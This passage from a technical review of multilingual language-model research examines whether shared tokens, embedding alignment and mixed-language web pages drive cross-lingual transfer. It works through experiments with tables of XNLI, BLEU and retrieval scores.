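The entity figure probably overstates the effect, because the entity examples again come from Wikipedia, as Philippy and colleagues note. Subtracting the score for direct fine-tuning only partly corrects for this, because direct fine-tuning also teaches the model what Wikipedia names look like in the new script. The loss also varied widely between languages. With web text, the entity gap was 8.6 points in Hindi but 34.7 in Arabic. Scores on XNLI, which doesn't use Wikipedia sentences about names, fell by 4.1 points on average, compared with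 the 1.4 that Wu and colleagues found for real languages.

### Does token alignment cause transfer?

To find out why transfer failed in some of these models, Deshpande and colleagues examined their token embeddings. For each token of the original, they found the nearest embedding in the copy and checked whether it belonged to the same token in the new script. The percentage of correct matches is the model's alignment score. They then ranked the models by alignment and by transfer. The rank correlation, which is 1 when the two rankings are identical, was .94 for XNLI, .93 for entities and .89 for tagging. They conclude that developers should improve alignment explicitly during pretraining.

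The correlation rests on the six models the paper lists, all with English as the original, and most of the agreement comes from the extremes. The copy with the same sentences in the same order had 90 percent of its tokens aligned, while the reversed and random copies in a new script had 0.16 and 0.01 percent. The relation is much looser between these extremes. The copy with French syntax had 57.3 percent of its tokens aligned and the copy made from web pages only 11.8 percent, yet both had an XNLI gap of 5.7 points. The copy made from other Wikipedia sentences transferred better than the one with French syntax, although fewer of its tokens matched.

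The experiments changed the text rather than setting alignment directly, and scrambled text could harm alignment and transfer separately. Some transfer also survives with almost no alignment by this measure. The model with reversed English in a new script still reached 55.7 percent on XNLI, 22 points above guessing. Its alignment score was only 0.16 percent, or about 64 tokens in a vocabulary of 40,000. Those tokens might include very common words such as "not", which are useful shortcuts on XNLI, or the later layers might match sentences whose token embeddings don't match.

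Real languages show a similar correlation. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) reports that when a model learns a task from examples in its prompt, transfer between two languages correlates more strongly with their alignment in the model's last layer than with their linguistic similarity. The strength of this correlation varies by task and model, and it does not establish whether alignment causes transfer or whether both depend on how well the model has learned the two languages.

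A better test is to change the alignment and see whether transfer follows. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) did this in *PreAlign* with a GPT-2-style model, English and a copy of English with separate tokens. Before the main pretraining, they trained the model to give each word and its counterpart similar vectors. XNLI accuracy in the copy rose from 74.9 to 79.3 percent, close to the 80.1 percent in English. This supports a causal role for alignment, but they also replaced 5 percent of the input words with their counterparts throughout pretraining, so part of the gain may come from the mixed text. Timing also mattered, as accuracy was 74.3 percent when they forced the alignment during pretraining and 75.5 percent when they added it afterwards.

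Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026), in *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*, obtained less encouraging results with XLM-R, a masked language model for about 100 languages. They trained it further on translations to bring its representations of matching words or sentences closer together, then fine-tuned it on English examples. When fine-tuning updated the whole model, the extra alignment changed tagging accuracy by −3 to +4 points and topic classification by −4 to +1. When they froze everything except a final classifier, aligning sentences improved topic classification by 10 to 15 points, but only to about the level that ordinary fine-tuning reached without extra alignment. They also found that the parameter changes that improve alignment are often almost unrelated to those that improve task performance.

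Other experiments show more clearly that alignment can improve without transfer. In the models of von Rad and colleagues, a fairer tokenizer improved alignment but not transfer. In the Othello experiments of Hua and colleagues, eight shared tokens were enough for a probe trained on one language to read the board from another, but fine-tuning the model on more games in one language made its predictions in the other worse. Despite the matching representations, transfer appeared only when the model had to predict moves from both languages using one shared set of output tokens.

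## GPT-style models with no shared vocabulary

Most of the evidence that languages can share features without having text tokens in common comes from masked models. In *False Friends Are Not Foes*, however, Kallini, Jurafsky, Potts and Bartelds tested GPT-style models on real languages and found that removing the shared tokens almost eliminated transfer from English.

The researchers trained 24 models, one for each combination of six language pairs and four degrees of vocabulary overlap. Each pair combined English with Spanish, German, Turkish, Chinese, Arabic or Swahili. Each model had 12 layers and 85 million parameters outside its embeddings, like the smallest GPT-2, and processed 6.6 billion tokens during training.

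### Renumbering the tokens

All four settings use the tokenizer of XLM-R, so the text always splits into the same pieces and only the numbers change. Let $N$ be the size of the vocabulary and $O'$ the set of tokens that the two languages may share. English tokens keep their numbers. A token $x$ in the other language becomes

$$x' = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } x \in O' \\ x + N & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

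Suppose the vocabulary has only ten tokens: *the* (0), *eats* (1), *apple* (2), *actor* (3), *pie* (4), the full stop (5), *el* (6), *mueve* (7), *come* (8) and *manzana* (9). English text uses tokens 0 to 5 and Spanish text uses 3 to 9. "Actor" means the same in both languages, but Spanish "pie" means "foot", so it is a false friend, a word that two languages spell alike but use with different meanings. The sentence "El actor mueve el pie." ("The actor moves his foot.") then gets these numbers:

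| Tokens shared | $O'$ | El | actor | mueve | el | pie | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All that overlap | 3, 4, 5 | 16 | 3 | 17 | 16 | 4 | 5 |
| Similar meaning only | 3, 5 | 16 | 3 | 17 | 16 | 14 | 5 |
| Dissimilar meaning only | 4 | 16 | 13 | 17 | 16 | 4 | 15 |
| None | none | 16 | 13 | 17 | 16 | 14 | 15 |

To sort the real tokens by meaning, Kallini and colleagues took 100 occurrences of each overlapping token in each language, averaged its vectors from a middle layer of XLM-R, and computed the cosine between the two averages. They ranked the tokens by this cosine and counted the upper half as similar and the lower half as dissimilar. Because the cut is at the middle of the ranking, the lower half probably includes word fragments as well as false friends, along with Spanish words such as "de" that occur in English mainly inside names. In the English–Spanish pair, tokens in the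 lower half make up 67 percent of the running Spanish text, compared with 19 percent for those in the upper half.

The "overlapping" category is also broad, since a token only has to occur somewhere in both collections. Such tokens make up 71 percent of the Chinese text, presumably because the English collection contains some stray Chinese. Removing the overlap also removes the link that code-switching provides, because an English word in a Chinese sentence gets a new token ID. In Chinese and Arabic, the overlapping tokens with similar meanings are often English words embedded in the text.

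### Transfer from English

Kallini and colleagues fine-tuned each model on English XNLI examples and tested it in the other language. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would score 33.3.

| Test language | All shared | Similar only | Dissimilar only | None shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 74.6 | 74.0 | 74.6 | 42.7 |
| German | 69.4 | 70.0 | 69.3 | 35.0 |
| Turkish | 49.5 | 56.1 | 52.3 | 37.8 |
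| Chinese | 63.3 | 60.4 | 55.9 | 36.4 |
| Arabic | 61.3 | 61.1 | 49.4 | 32.9 |
| Swahili | 48.2 | 49.3 | 43.5 | 33.8 |

Without shared tokens, the models kept 23 percent of their margin over guessing in Spanish, 5 percent in German and none in Arabic. Their English accuracy was between 75 and 79 percent in every setting, so they had still learned the task.

Results on question answering were similar. Without shared tokens, the word-level F1 score fell from 52.8 to 7.5 in Spanish, from 45.1 to 5.1 in German, from 22.2 to 5.7 in Turkish, from 26.1 to 2.7 in Chinese and from 29.6 to 6.1 in Arabic. English scores stayed between 61 and 64. The test has no Swahili version.

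There was only one model per setting, so the smaller differences are hard to interpret. Turkish scored higher on XNLI when only the similar tokens were shared than when all were. Either sharing the dissimilar tokens lowered the score, or two training runs can differ by several points by chance. The paper's significance tests can't distinguish between these explanations, because they cover chance variation in the test questions but not in training. The drop in the last column is too large and too consistent to come from chance variation in training.

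Arabic is the best language for comparing the two kinds of anchor, because similar and dissimilar tokens make up nearly equal shares of the Arabic text (10 and 8 percent). Sharing the similar tokens raised XNLI accuracy by 28 points, while sharing the dissimilar tokens raised it by 16. In question answering, the gains were 23 and 3 points. Anchors therefore help much more when their meanings match, but even poorly matched anchors help. The dissimilar tokens had the advantage of being over three times as common in the English text.

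Anchors can also help for reasons unrelated to meaning. Škrjanec, Winther and colleagues (2026), in *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?*, trained GPT-2-sized models on Dutch and English and controlled which words shared an embedding across the two languages. Words with a shared embedding were easier for the model to predict than comparable words from one language. This was true of words like "winter", which means the same in both languages, and of false friends like "brand", which is Dutch for "fire". Word frequency explained most of the benefit, since a shared embedding is trained on text from both languages. Human readers of Dutch and English show no such advantage for false friends.

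### The same content in both languages

Kallini and colleagues trained their models on text from CCMatrix, a large collection of web sentences with their translations. They shuffled the sentences, so a sentence would rarely have appeared next to its translation. The English and Arabic text still had the same content, sentence by sentence, and the models used the same layers for both languages. Yet without shared tokens, accuracy on Arabic XNLI was no better than guessing.

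The Spanish and German collections were larger than the training budget, so the models may have missed the translations of some sentences. This can't explain the Arabic and Swahili results, because those models went through their collections 2.4 and almost 29 times, respectively. As with the reversed Bible, shared content was not enough to produce transfer, and this time the text had ordinary word order.

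### Similar meanings and misleading anchors

Before fine-tuning, Kallini and colleagues also tested whether the models represented the same meaning similarly in both languages. For each language pair, they took the 500 overlapping tokens whose meanings were most similar across the two languages and the 500 whose meanings were least similar. They averaged each token's layer 6 vectors in each language and computed the cosine between the two averages. If a model matches the languages by meaning, the cosines should be higher for the first group.

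They report the difference as Cohen's $d$, the gap between the two group averages divided by the typical spread within a group:

$$d = \frac{\bar{c}_{\text{similar}} - \bar{c}_{\text{dissimilar}}}{s}$$

| Language | All shared | Similar only | Dissimilar only | None shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2.1 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| German | 2.5 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Turkish | 1.8 | 3.5 | −1.2 | 0.6 |
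| Chinese | 1.4 | 2.6 | −1.4 | 0.5 |
| Arabic | 1.3 | 1.9 | −1.0 | 0.6 |
| Swahili | 1.7 | 2.6 | −1.6 | 0.7 |

Even without shared tokens, similar meanings were closer than dissimilar ones in all six pairs. The effect was between 0.5 and 1.0, compared with 1.3 to 5.1 in the first two columns. The very large values in the second column are partly due to the setup, which gives similar tokens the same embedding in both languages but not dissimilar ones. Comparing the first column with the last is fairer because each treats similar and dissimilar tokens alike. If the cosines follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen similar token has a higher cosine than a randomly chosen dissimilar one about 81 to 96 percent of the time when all tokens are shared and 63 to 77 percent when none are, compared with 50 percent by chance.

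These GPT-style models learned some features that respond to the same meaning in two languages, even though the languages shared no tokens. But the match was too weak for an XNLI classifier to transfer from English to Arabic.

In the third column, the four languages most distant from English have negative values, meaning that when only the dissimilar tokens shared a number, the model represented them as more alike across the languages than tokens that share a meaning. This similarity is a clear artifact of the vocabulary, because it comes from the shared number and not from anything in the world. In Spanish and German the effect was close to zero. Kallini and colleagues suggest that context corrects a misleading anchor more easily when the languages are closely related. They also say in their appendix that the dissimilar tokens' advantage reverses during training, but the final values for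 the four distant languages are still clearly negative.

The Dutch–English models depend on the vocabulary in a similar way. When Škrjanec and colleagues gave words such as "winter", which mean the same in both languages, a separate embedding for each language, the model represented their Dutch and English uses as quite dissimilar, even though the languages still shared punctuation and names. Sharing names evidently did little to align the rest of the vocabulary, at least in a model that processed 400 million tokens twice.

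However, anchors may not have to link every pair of languages directly. In another Othello experiment, Hua and colleagues had one language share some tokens with a second language and different tokens with a third. The second and third languages had no tokens in common, but their representations still became much better aligned. A model trained on a hundred languages could similarly link two languages with few common words through other languages, which a bilingual experiment can't show.

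### A grammatical rule carried into English

Yamaguchi and colleagues used the same renumbering method to test whether a grammatical rule transfers. In "The dogs on the donkey play", the verb agrees with its subject, "dogs", not with the nearest noun, "donkey". In most short sentences, such as "The dogs play", the subject is also the nearest noun, so a model needs longer sentences to learn which one the verb agrees with.

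GPT-2-sized models were trained first on Wikipedia text in English, German, Russian or Japanese, and then on English text without any sentences that could distinguish between the rules. For half of the models, the first text included many such sentences. The table shows, in percentage points, how much these sentences improved the models' choice between correct and incorrect English verbs.

| First language | All tokens shared | 1,000 tokens shared | None shared |
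|---|---|---|---|
| English | +5.5 | +5.8 | +0.8 |
| German | +1.7 | +2.7 | +0.8 |
| Russian | +1.0 | +1.6 | +0.1 |
| Japanese | +0.5 | +0.1 | −0.3 |

The first row shows the English-only case mentioned earlier, in which models with separate token numbers had to relearn English as if it were a new language.

All the effects are small. Even with all tokens shared, the English models chose the right verb only 61.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In a statistical model of all the runs, overlap clearly increased the benefit for English, but the individual results for German, Russian and Japanese are compatible with no difference. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about a copy of English than about pairs of real languages.

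The 1,000 shared tokens are a small part of the 64,000-token vocabulary, but they make up about 50 to 60 percent of the running English text in the second stage, so they provide more overlap than their number suggests. Schäfer and colleagues likewise found that sharing a small part of the vocabulary between two copies of English made a GPT-style model noticeably better at predicting text, though they didn't test grammar.

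Unlike in the other experiments, Yamaguchi and colleagues froze all the layers during the second stage and trained only the embeddings. The new tokens could still have used the old rule if they had learned embeddings that fit the existing layers, but they had less opportunity to do so than in joint training, where the layers can adapt to both languages at once. Yamaguchi and colleagues therefore caution against applying the result to ordinary multilingual training.

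### Why the masked models gave different results

Removing the shared tokens lowered Spanish XNLI scores by 1.4 points in K and colleagues' masked models, and scores by about one point on average in Wu and colleagues' masked models. In Kallini and colleagues' GPT-style models, the Spanish score fell by 32 points. The experiments differ in several ways, and none of these papers varies them one at a time.

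The most obvious possible explanation is the training objective. A GPT-style model has to produce the next token in the right language at every position, which favors keeping the languages apart in its upper layers. *Understanding Cross-Lingual Alignment* (2024), a survey, notes that generative models have to balance language-neutral and language-specific elements in new ways. The Othello models are consistent with this explanation, since they transferred only when both languages had the same output tokens. But a masked model also has to predict tokens in the right language, though only at some positions.

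The idea that the training objective explains the conflict is still conjecture, and a direct comparison of the two objectives supports it only indirectly. *A Comparison of Language Modeling and Translation as Multilingual Pretraining Objectives* (2024) trained masked and autoregressive models under matched conditions. The masked models generally did better after fine-tuning, while the autoregressive models did well in tests with probes. But every task was within a single language, so the comparison doesn't show which objective is better at matching languages.

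Li and colleagues' GPT-2-style model scored 74.9 percent on XNLI in a copy of English that shared no tokens with the original, even without their extra alignment step. The copy is easier to match than Spanish because its grammar is identical to English, but the result shows that an autoregressive model can transfer well between vocabularies with no tokens in common.

A more concrete possibility is that the GPT-style model lacked the hidden anchors that tie languages together in BERT. Shared position embeddings mattered most in Dufter and Schütze's small models, and Kallini and colleagues used rotary positions, which don't provide this tie. Next-token training also lacks BERT's random replacement, although removing that step alone had made little difference, and so had separating the special tokens. When Dufter and Schütze removed all three ties from a full-sized BERT, German accuracy fell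 to 37 percent, close to the GPT-style model's 35 percent.

Two results are evidence against hidden anchors as a full explanation. The masked models of Wu and colleagues still transferred well without them. The models of Yamaguchi and colleagues used GPT-2's learned position embeddings for both languages, yet the grammatical rule failed to transfer. The training objective and the hidden anchors could both contribute. Training a masked and an autoregressive model on the same text with disjoint vocabularies, each with and without shared position embeddings, would separate their effects.

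Model size is an unlikely cause. These models have 12 layers and 85 million parameters outside the embeddings, which makes them about as large as a standard BERT. In later experiments with invented facts, much larger GPT-style models also failed to connect disjoint vocabularies.

In the models without overlap, the similarities hardly changed between 20,000 and 100,000 training steps. Schäfer and colleagues also found that, with longer training, a model trained on two equally common copies of English did worse relative to one trained on a single copy. But sharing appeared late in the small models of Dufter and Schütze, and Kallini and colleagues leave training beyond 100,000 steps to future work, so a very late match remains possible.

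Fine-tuning could have damaged a weak match between the two languages' tokens. Kallini and colleagues trained for five passes on English XNLI examples and kept the version that did best in English, which wouldn't preserve performance in the other language. But the tokens were poorly matched before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning can't have caused the whole problem.

The training text may also matter in ways not tested in the appendix. Shuffling the sentences removed the longer context that Liu and colleagues found useful for matching words in BERT. But Schäfer and colleagues trained on books and still found the same failure between equally common copies.

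The balance between the languages could explain some of the variation among GPT-style models. Schäfer and colleagues found that when one copy of English made up 90 percent of the training text, the model predicted the rare copy as well as a single-language model with twice as much text. The cosine between corresponding embeddings also rose from 0.02 to 0.28. But a similar imbalance between English and French didn't make their representations more alike, and the masked models of K and colleagues matched languages with equal amounts of text, so balance can't account for the difference between GPT-style and masked models.

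### The same structure learned twice

A model with a low transfer score may still have learned the same structures for both of its languages. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-style models with 360 million and 7 billion parameters on two copies of English with separate token numbers. They added texts about 2,048 invented facts, such as that a certain company sells silver-plated bicycles, and controlled how often each fact appeared in each copy.

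To measure sharing, they estimated how much each appearance of a fact in copy $B$ improved answers in copy $A$, and divided it by the improvement from an appearance in $A$ itself:

$$\text{score}_{B \to A} = 100 \times \frac{\beta_B}{\beta_A}$$

A score of 100 percent would mean that it makes no difference which copy a fact appears in. The smaller model scored −2.6 percent and the larger one −1.5 percent, so effectively no knowledge transferred between the copies. Giving both copies the same background text raised the smaller model's score only to −0.1 percent.

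But the two sets of embeddings had a similar structure, and a linear transformation could largely align them, even though tokens weren't near their counterparts in the model's own space. As with the two models described earlier, the representations had the same shape but pointed in different directions, though here both sets were inside one model with all its layers shared.

Kallini and colleagues didn't look for such a transformation, so their near-chance scores may partly reflect the same situation. If so, their result is strong evidence that GPT-style models often need anchors to bring two languages into common coordinates, but much weaker evidence that the models learn different concepts from the two languages.

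Gaber and colleagues also varied how much of its embedding each token shared with its counterpart. The score was 8.6 percent when they shared 20 percent and 82.7 percent when they shared half. When the two copies started with identical embeddings that could then change freely, the score was 78.6 percent. Training thus preserved most of an existing match but did not produce one by itself.

Ordinary overlap between real languages barely helped the smaller model recall the invented facts in the other language. With a shared tokenizer, it scored only 0.9 percent for English and Arabic and 1.9 percent for English and Russian. Yet natural overlap was enough for Kallini and colleagues' English–Arabic model to reach 61 percent on XNLI. Recognising a contradiction in Arabic after learning from English examples evidently requires much less sharing than recalling in Arabic a fact that appeared only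 in English.

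## Deleting mixed-language pages from web training data

Web text usually contains some parallel data, meaning text paired with its translation. Developers often say that a language model had none when they mean that nobody added translations on purpose. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) examined the training text of PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter GPT-style model. They found over 30 million English sentences paired with translations, covering all 44 languages they searched for.

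They divided the text into passages of up to 2,048 tokens, each from a single document, and used a program to label the language of every token. For most languages, a passage counted as bilingual if it had a run of at least ten English tokens and a run of at least five in the other language. They then used a separate model, which gives translations similar vectors, to find sentence pairs in these passages with closely matching vectors. About 1.4 percent of passages were bilingual, and 0.34 percent contained at least one translated sentence. These are minimum figures, since the search covered only pairs with English and could find only whole sentences.

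In a sample of 100 English–French passages, 20 contained translations and another 20 contained looser matches such as summaries or paraphrases. Ten were code-switched conversations, 21 cited foreign names or titles, 24 combined unrelated text from one page, and five were errors.

Languages with more text also tended to have more passages with translations (a correlation of 0.94). French had 6.6 million translated sentences and Gujarati about 5,300. If a model handles French better than Gujarati, the reason could be the extra text or the extra translations, and comparing more languages won't show which.

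Text that developers have filtered to keep only English still contains other languages. In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) ran a language classifier over six "English" collections. RoBERTa's training text included about 222 million tokens in other languages, or 0.78 percent, with roughly 40 million in Spanish and 38 million in German. C4, the web collection used to train T5, had about 406 million, even though its makers had already used a classifier to remove non-English text. BERT's smaller collection had 1.3 million. Blevins and Zettlemoyer read 200 of the C4 lines that their classifier had marked as non-English and found 22 that mixed English with another language and four that contained translations.

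They also tested how well these models tag parts of speech in other languages. A simple classifier using T5's vectors tagged 92.9 percent of German words correctly, compared with 92.0 percent for one using multilingual BERT's. Giving each word its most common label gets 82 percent right. Both classifiers were trained on labelled German examples, so the result shows that T5 had learned some German, but not that it shares features between German and English. In Arabic, a classifier using RoBERTa's vectors tagged only 78.9 percent of words correctly, while giving each word its most common label gets 90.1 percent right.

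RoBERTa's accuracy in a language correlated more strongly with how much text in that language had leaked into its training data than with how similar the language's grammar was to English. The rank correlation with the amount of text was 0.59 for the smaller version of the model and 0.67 for the larger. An "English" model has therefore usually been trained on some German and Spanish too, which weakens any comparison that treats it as monolingual.

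### Smaller copies of PaLM without translations

Briakou and colleagues measured the effect of the translations by training smaller versions of PaLM, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They first replaced the passages that contained translations, about 0.5 percent of the training text, with other bilingual text. Then they replaced all the bilingual text with text in single languages other than English, and finally they replaced everything that wasn't English.

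The table shows average BLEU scores for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English, with no worked examples in the prompt. BLEU rates a translation from 0 to 100 by how many of its words and short phrases also appear in a human translation.

| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| No translations | 5.1 | 22.2 |
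| No bilingual text | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| English only | 1.1 | 17.3 |

Without translations in the training data, the small model lost more than half of its score, while the larger one lost less than two points. With five worked examples in the prompt, the larger model lost 3.0 points without translations and 4.5 without any bilingual text. Both models processed the same amount of text, so the larger one evidently depended much less on translations.

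The larger English-only model's score of 17.3 may come partly from text in other languages that a language classifier mistook for English when the training data was filtered. The model could translate only from languages that use the Latin alphabet. A phrase like "le président de la nation" is easy to guess from English alone, and a little leaked French would help with harder phrases.

### A filter for mixed-language pages

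In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) removed translations and code-switched text separately. They trained GPT-style models with 1.35 billion parameters on English and either French, German or Spanish, using 60 billion tokens of web text per language.

Their filter has two stages. The first splits a page into sentences and uses a classifier to estimate how likely each sentence is to be in English or, for example, French. It averages these estimates over the page, giving long sentences more weight, and rescales them into two shares, $P_{\text{en}}$ and $P_{\text{fr}}$, that add up to one. The page's entropy measures how mixed it is:

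$$H = -P_{\text{en}}\log P_{\text{en}} - P_{\text{fr}}\log P_{\text{fr}}$$

A page entirely in one language has an entropy of 0, and a page split evenly between two languages has an entropy of 0.69 (with natural logarithms). The filter selects every page with an entropy above 0.1, the value for a page with about 2 percent of its text in the second language. This stage selects about 5 percent of all pages.

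In the second stage, Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter language model, filters out selected pages that aren't actually bilingual, which leaves about 2 percent of the corpus. The model then sorts the remaining pages into three groups. Parallel pages give the same content in both languages, such as an Airbnb listing in French and English. Code-switched pages use both languages for related content without translating it, as when an English article quotes a French song. The other pages combine unrelated text, such as an English article about forest fires with a French notice about updating Flash Player.

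| | English–German | English–Spanish | English–French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed pages, share of corpus | 2.8% | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Parallel, share of mixed pages | 10% | 17% | 15% |
| Code-switched, share of mixed pages | 75% | 69% | 73% |
| Unrelated, share of mixed pages | 15% | 14% | 12% |

On average, 14 percent of the mixed pages are parallel and 72 percent are code-switched. Parallel pages therefore make up about 0.3 percent of the corpus, close to the 0.34 percent of passages in PaLM's training text that contain translations. In the French data, many parallel pages come from online dictionaries, travel sites and doctoral theses with abstracts in two languages. Code-switched pages come mostly from social media, forums and shops.

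For each pair of languages, Shao and colleagues trained one model on all the pages, one without the mixed pages, one with only the parallel pages put back and one with only the code-switched pages put back. They trained all 12 models from scratch for the same number of steps, on about 143 billion tokens.

### Translation falls by more than half

The models translated test sentences after five worked examples in the prompt. These are their BLEU scores:

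| Direction | All pages | No mixed pages | Parallel pages restored | Code-switched pages restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 16.2 | 5.0 | 17.0 | 4.6 |
| German to English | 24.6 | 14.5 | 21.3 | 14.9 |
| English to Spanish | 17.7 | 6.6 | 17.3 | 11.4 |
| Spanish to English | 21.4 | 8.3 | 20.1 | 16.0 |
| English to French | 25.4 | 12.1 | 22.7 | 17.4 |
| French to English | 28.6 | 15.3 | 28.8 | 18.7 |
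| Average, as reported | 22.3 | 9.8 | 20.2 | 12.4 |

The reported averages differ slightly from the averages of the rows above them, which are 10.3, 21.2 and 13.8 in the last three columns. By either set of averages, removing 2 percent of the pages cut the score by more than half, and restoring the parallel pages among them recovered most of the loss.

Shao and colleagues describe the contribution of code-switched pages as minimal, which is true of German, where restoring them made almost no difference. But in Spanish, restoring them recovered more than half of the loss when translating into English and over 40 percent when translating from English. In French, it recovered a quarter to two-fifths. With only one model per setting, some of this variation may be chance. Some code-switched pages may also contain translations, such as a foreign quotation followed by its meaning, because the filter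 gives each page a single label. Still, code-switched pages outnumber parallel ones by about five to one, so each one helped far less on average than a parallel page.

Model size probably matters too. These models have 1.35 billion parameters, close to the size of the smaller PaLM copy, which also depended heavily on translations. The 8-billion-parameter copy did not, so a larger model might lose much less from the same filter. Shao and colleagues list the lack of larger models as a limitation.

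### Answers in the wrong language

A low BLEU score can mean that a model translates badly or that it doesn't translate at all. Shao and colleagues therefore checked the language of 1,000 answers to requests for translations into German.

| Training text | Answers in German | BLEU, German answers only |
|---|---|---|
| All pages | 86.6% | 17.4 |
| No mixed pages | 43.6% | 7.7 |
| Parallel pages restored | 89.7% | 17.8 |
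| Code-switched pages restored | 45.2% | 6.2 |

The model trained without mixed-language pages answered in German only half as often as the model trained on all pages, and most of its other answers just repeated the English. When it did answer in German, it scored 7.7, compared with 17.4 for the model trained on all pages. Together, these two failures roughly account for the fall in the overall score from 16.2 to 5.0. The caption for these figures instead gives 18.5 and 25.1 for the German answers. That would make the drop in quality much smaller, but such high scores are hard to reconcile with the overall ones.

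Answering in the wrong language is poor evidence that a model lacks shared features, because a model that can translate may still fail to identify the task from the prompt. The full PaLM model, which translates well, made the same mistake. When Briakou and colleagues prompted it to translate out of English without examples, it used the right language only 69 percent of the time. Replacing the target language's English name in the prompt with its own name, such as "Français:" instead of "French:", raised this to 97 percent, and adding five examples raised it to 99.9 percent.

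Parallel pages, which contain the same text in two languages, can teach a model to recognise the task of translation. Briakou and colleagues found the label "French:" before a translated sentence 415 times in PaLM's training text, along with many similar labels for other languages. A model trained without parallel pages has little basis for predicting a German sentence after an English one. When Shao and colleagues put the parallel pages back, they restored both examples of translation and evidence about which words match across languages, so the recovery in BLEU doesn't separate the two effects.

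The quality of the German answers is better evidence of how closely the model matches the two languages. Shao and colleagues read 100 of them and found that the model without mixed pages usually preserved who did what to whom but lost detail. It left "immediately" out of its translation of "The students should receive a grant immediately", and elsewhere it translated "kids" as "Familie" ("family"). The model seems to match meanings across the languages approximately, without producing the exact word.

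### Matching sentences without matching words

Shao and colleagues measured alignment separately for single words and whole sentences. They used retrieval to match each word or sentence to its translation, with 2,000 word pairs from a bilingual dictionary and 3,000 translated sentences, so guessing would be right less than 0.1 percent of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct matches in four layers of the models.

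| Layer | Sentences, all pages | Sentences, no mixed pages | Words, all pages | Words, no mixed pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 5.8 | 8.3 |
| 6 | 60.6 | 55.9 | 40.7 | 19.7 |
| 12 | 93.7 | 92.5 | 68.7 | 55.1 |
| 23 | 81.2 | 79.4 | 25.5 | 18.4 |

At layer 12, in the middle of the network, removing the mixed-language pages lowered sentence retrieval by just over one point and word retrieval by almost 14. At layer 6, word retrieval fell by half. Models trained only on single-language pages therefore matched sentences across languages almost as well as models trained on the complete corpus, but were clearly worse at matching individual words.

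The two results are compatible because a sentence contains many clues. Suppose a model can only place each French word in a group of ten related English words, so that "enfants" might mean "kids", "family" or "parents". It would pick the right word only about one time in ten. But if there are 2,000 words in all, a random English word belongs to the right group with a probability of just 1 in 200. The chance that five words of an unrelated sentence all fall into the right groups is

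$$\left(\frac{10}{2000}\right)^5 \approx 3 \times 10^{-12}$$

Real sentences are less random than this, but the example shows why a coarse match between words is enough to find the right sentence among 3,000. A model could therefore do well at sentence retrieval with one shared feature for both "kids" and "family", rather than a precise feature for each, even though this wouldn't be enough to translate the sentence well.

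The word test may also exaggerate what the models lost. A GPT-style model normally works out a word's meaning from the text before it, but a dictionary pair provides no such context. Online dictionaries, which are among the main sources of the parallel pages, also present words without context, so removing them removes the training text that most resembles the test. Testing the same words inside sentences would show whether the models had lost the match between translations or only the ability to find it without context.

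The low figures at layer 0 fit the earlier evidence that the match forms inside the network. They were no higher with the mixed pages than without them. The few words that matched there could be mostly words spelled the same in both languages, which have the same embedding from the start. If the sentence vectors are averages over tokens, the 1.8 percent for sentences also means that shared names and numbers alone can't identify many translations. Later layers could still use these names and numbers as a starting point.

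Shao and colleagues report retrieval results only for models trained on all pages or without any mixed pages. The BLEU scores suggest that parallel pages account for most of the difference in word alignment. Restoring one type of page at a time and repeating the retrieval test would settle this. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* compares models trained with different amounts of added translations and also finds only a minimal effect on alignment.

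### Is understanding really unaffected?

Scores on standard tests stayed roughly the same without mixed-language pages, and Shao and colleagues conclude that understanding and reasoning across languages hardly depend on them. But many of the scores were so close to chance that they had little room to fall. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for models trained on all pages and, after the slash, for those trained without the mixed-language ones. PAWS-X tests whether a model can tell if two similarly worded sentences mean the same thing. ARC consists of school science questions, and HellaSwag involves choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage.

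| Test | Guessing | German | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | 33 | 44.5 / 43.4 | 43.5 / 42.3 | 44.6 / 44.0 |
| PAWS-X | 50 | 51.9 / 52.0 | 50.1 / 53.1 | 52.6 / 47.9 |
| ARC | about 25 | 22.9 / 24.1 | 28.6 / 29.7 | 29.1 / 26.4 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 34.8 / 35.0 | 38.6 / 38.6 | 38.0 / 38.5 |

Scores on PAWS-X and ARC were close to what random guessing would give, so they had little room to fall. Scores on XNLI and HellaSwag were further above chance, and deleting the mixed-language pages hardly changed them.

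A larger problem is that none of these tests measures transfer between languages. In the German version of XNLI, both sentences and the five examples in the prompt are in German. The models had processed around 60 billion tokens of German, so they could answer without using any features shared with English, and their scores don't show whether such features exist. The XNLI scores from the earlier experiments with BERT were evidence about sharing because those models learned the task from English examples and applied it to another language.

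Shao and colleagues argue that knowledge passes between the languages. With all pages present, the three models had the same English text but different partner languages, and their English HellaSwag scores differed. They take this as a sign that the partner language influences the English results, and they point out that the English–French scores stayed the same when they removed the mixed pages. But two models with the same training text would also differ somewhat by chance, and with one run per setting there's no way to tell how much. A partner language can also affect English by competing for parameters, even if the two languages share no features.

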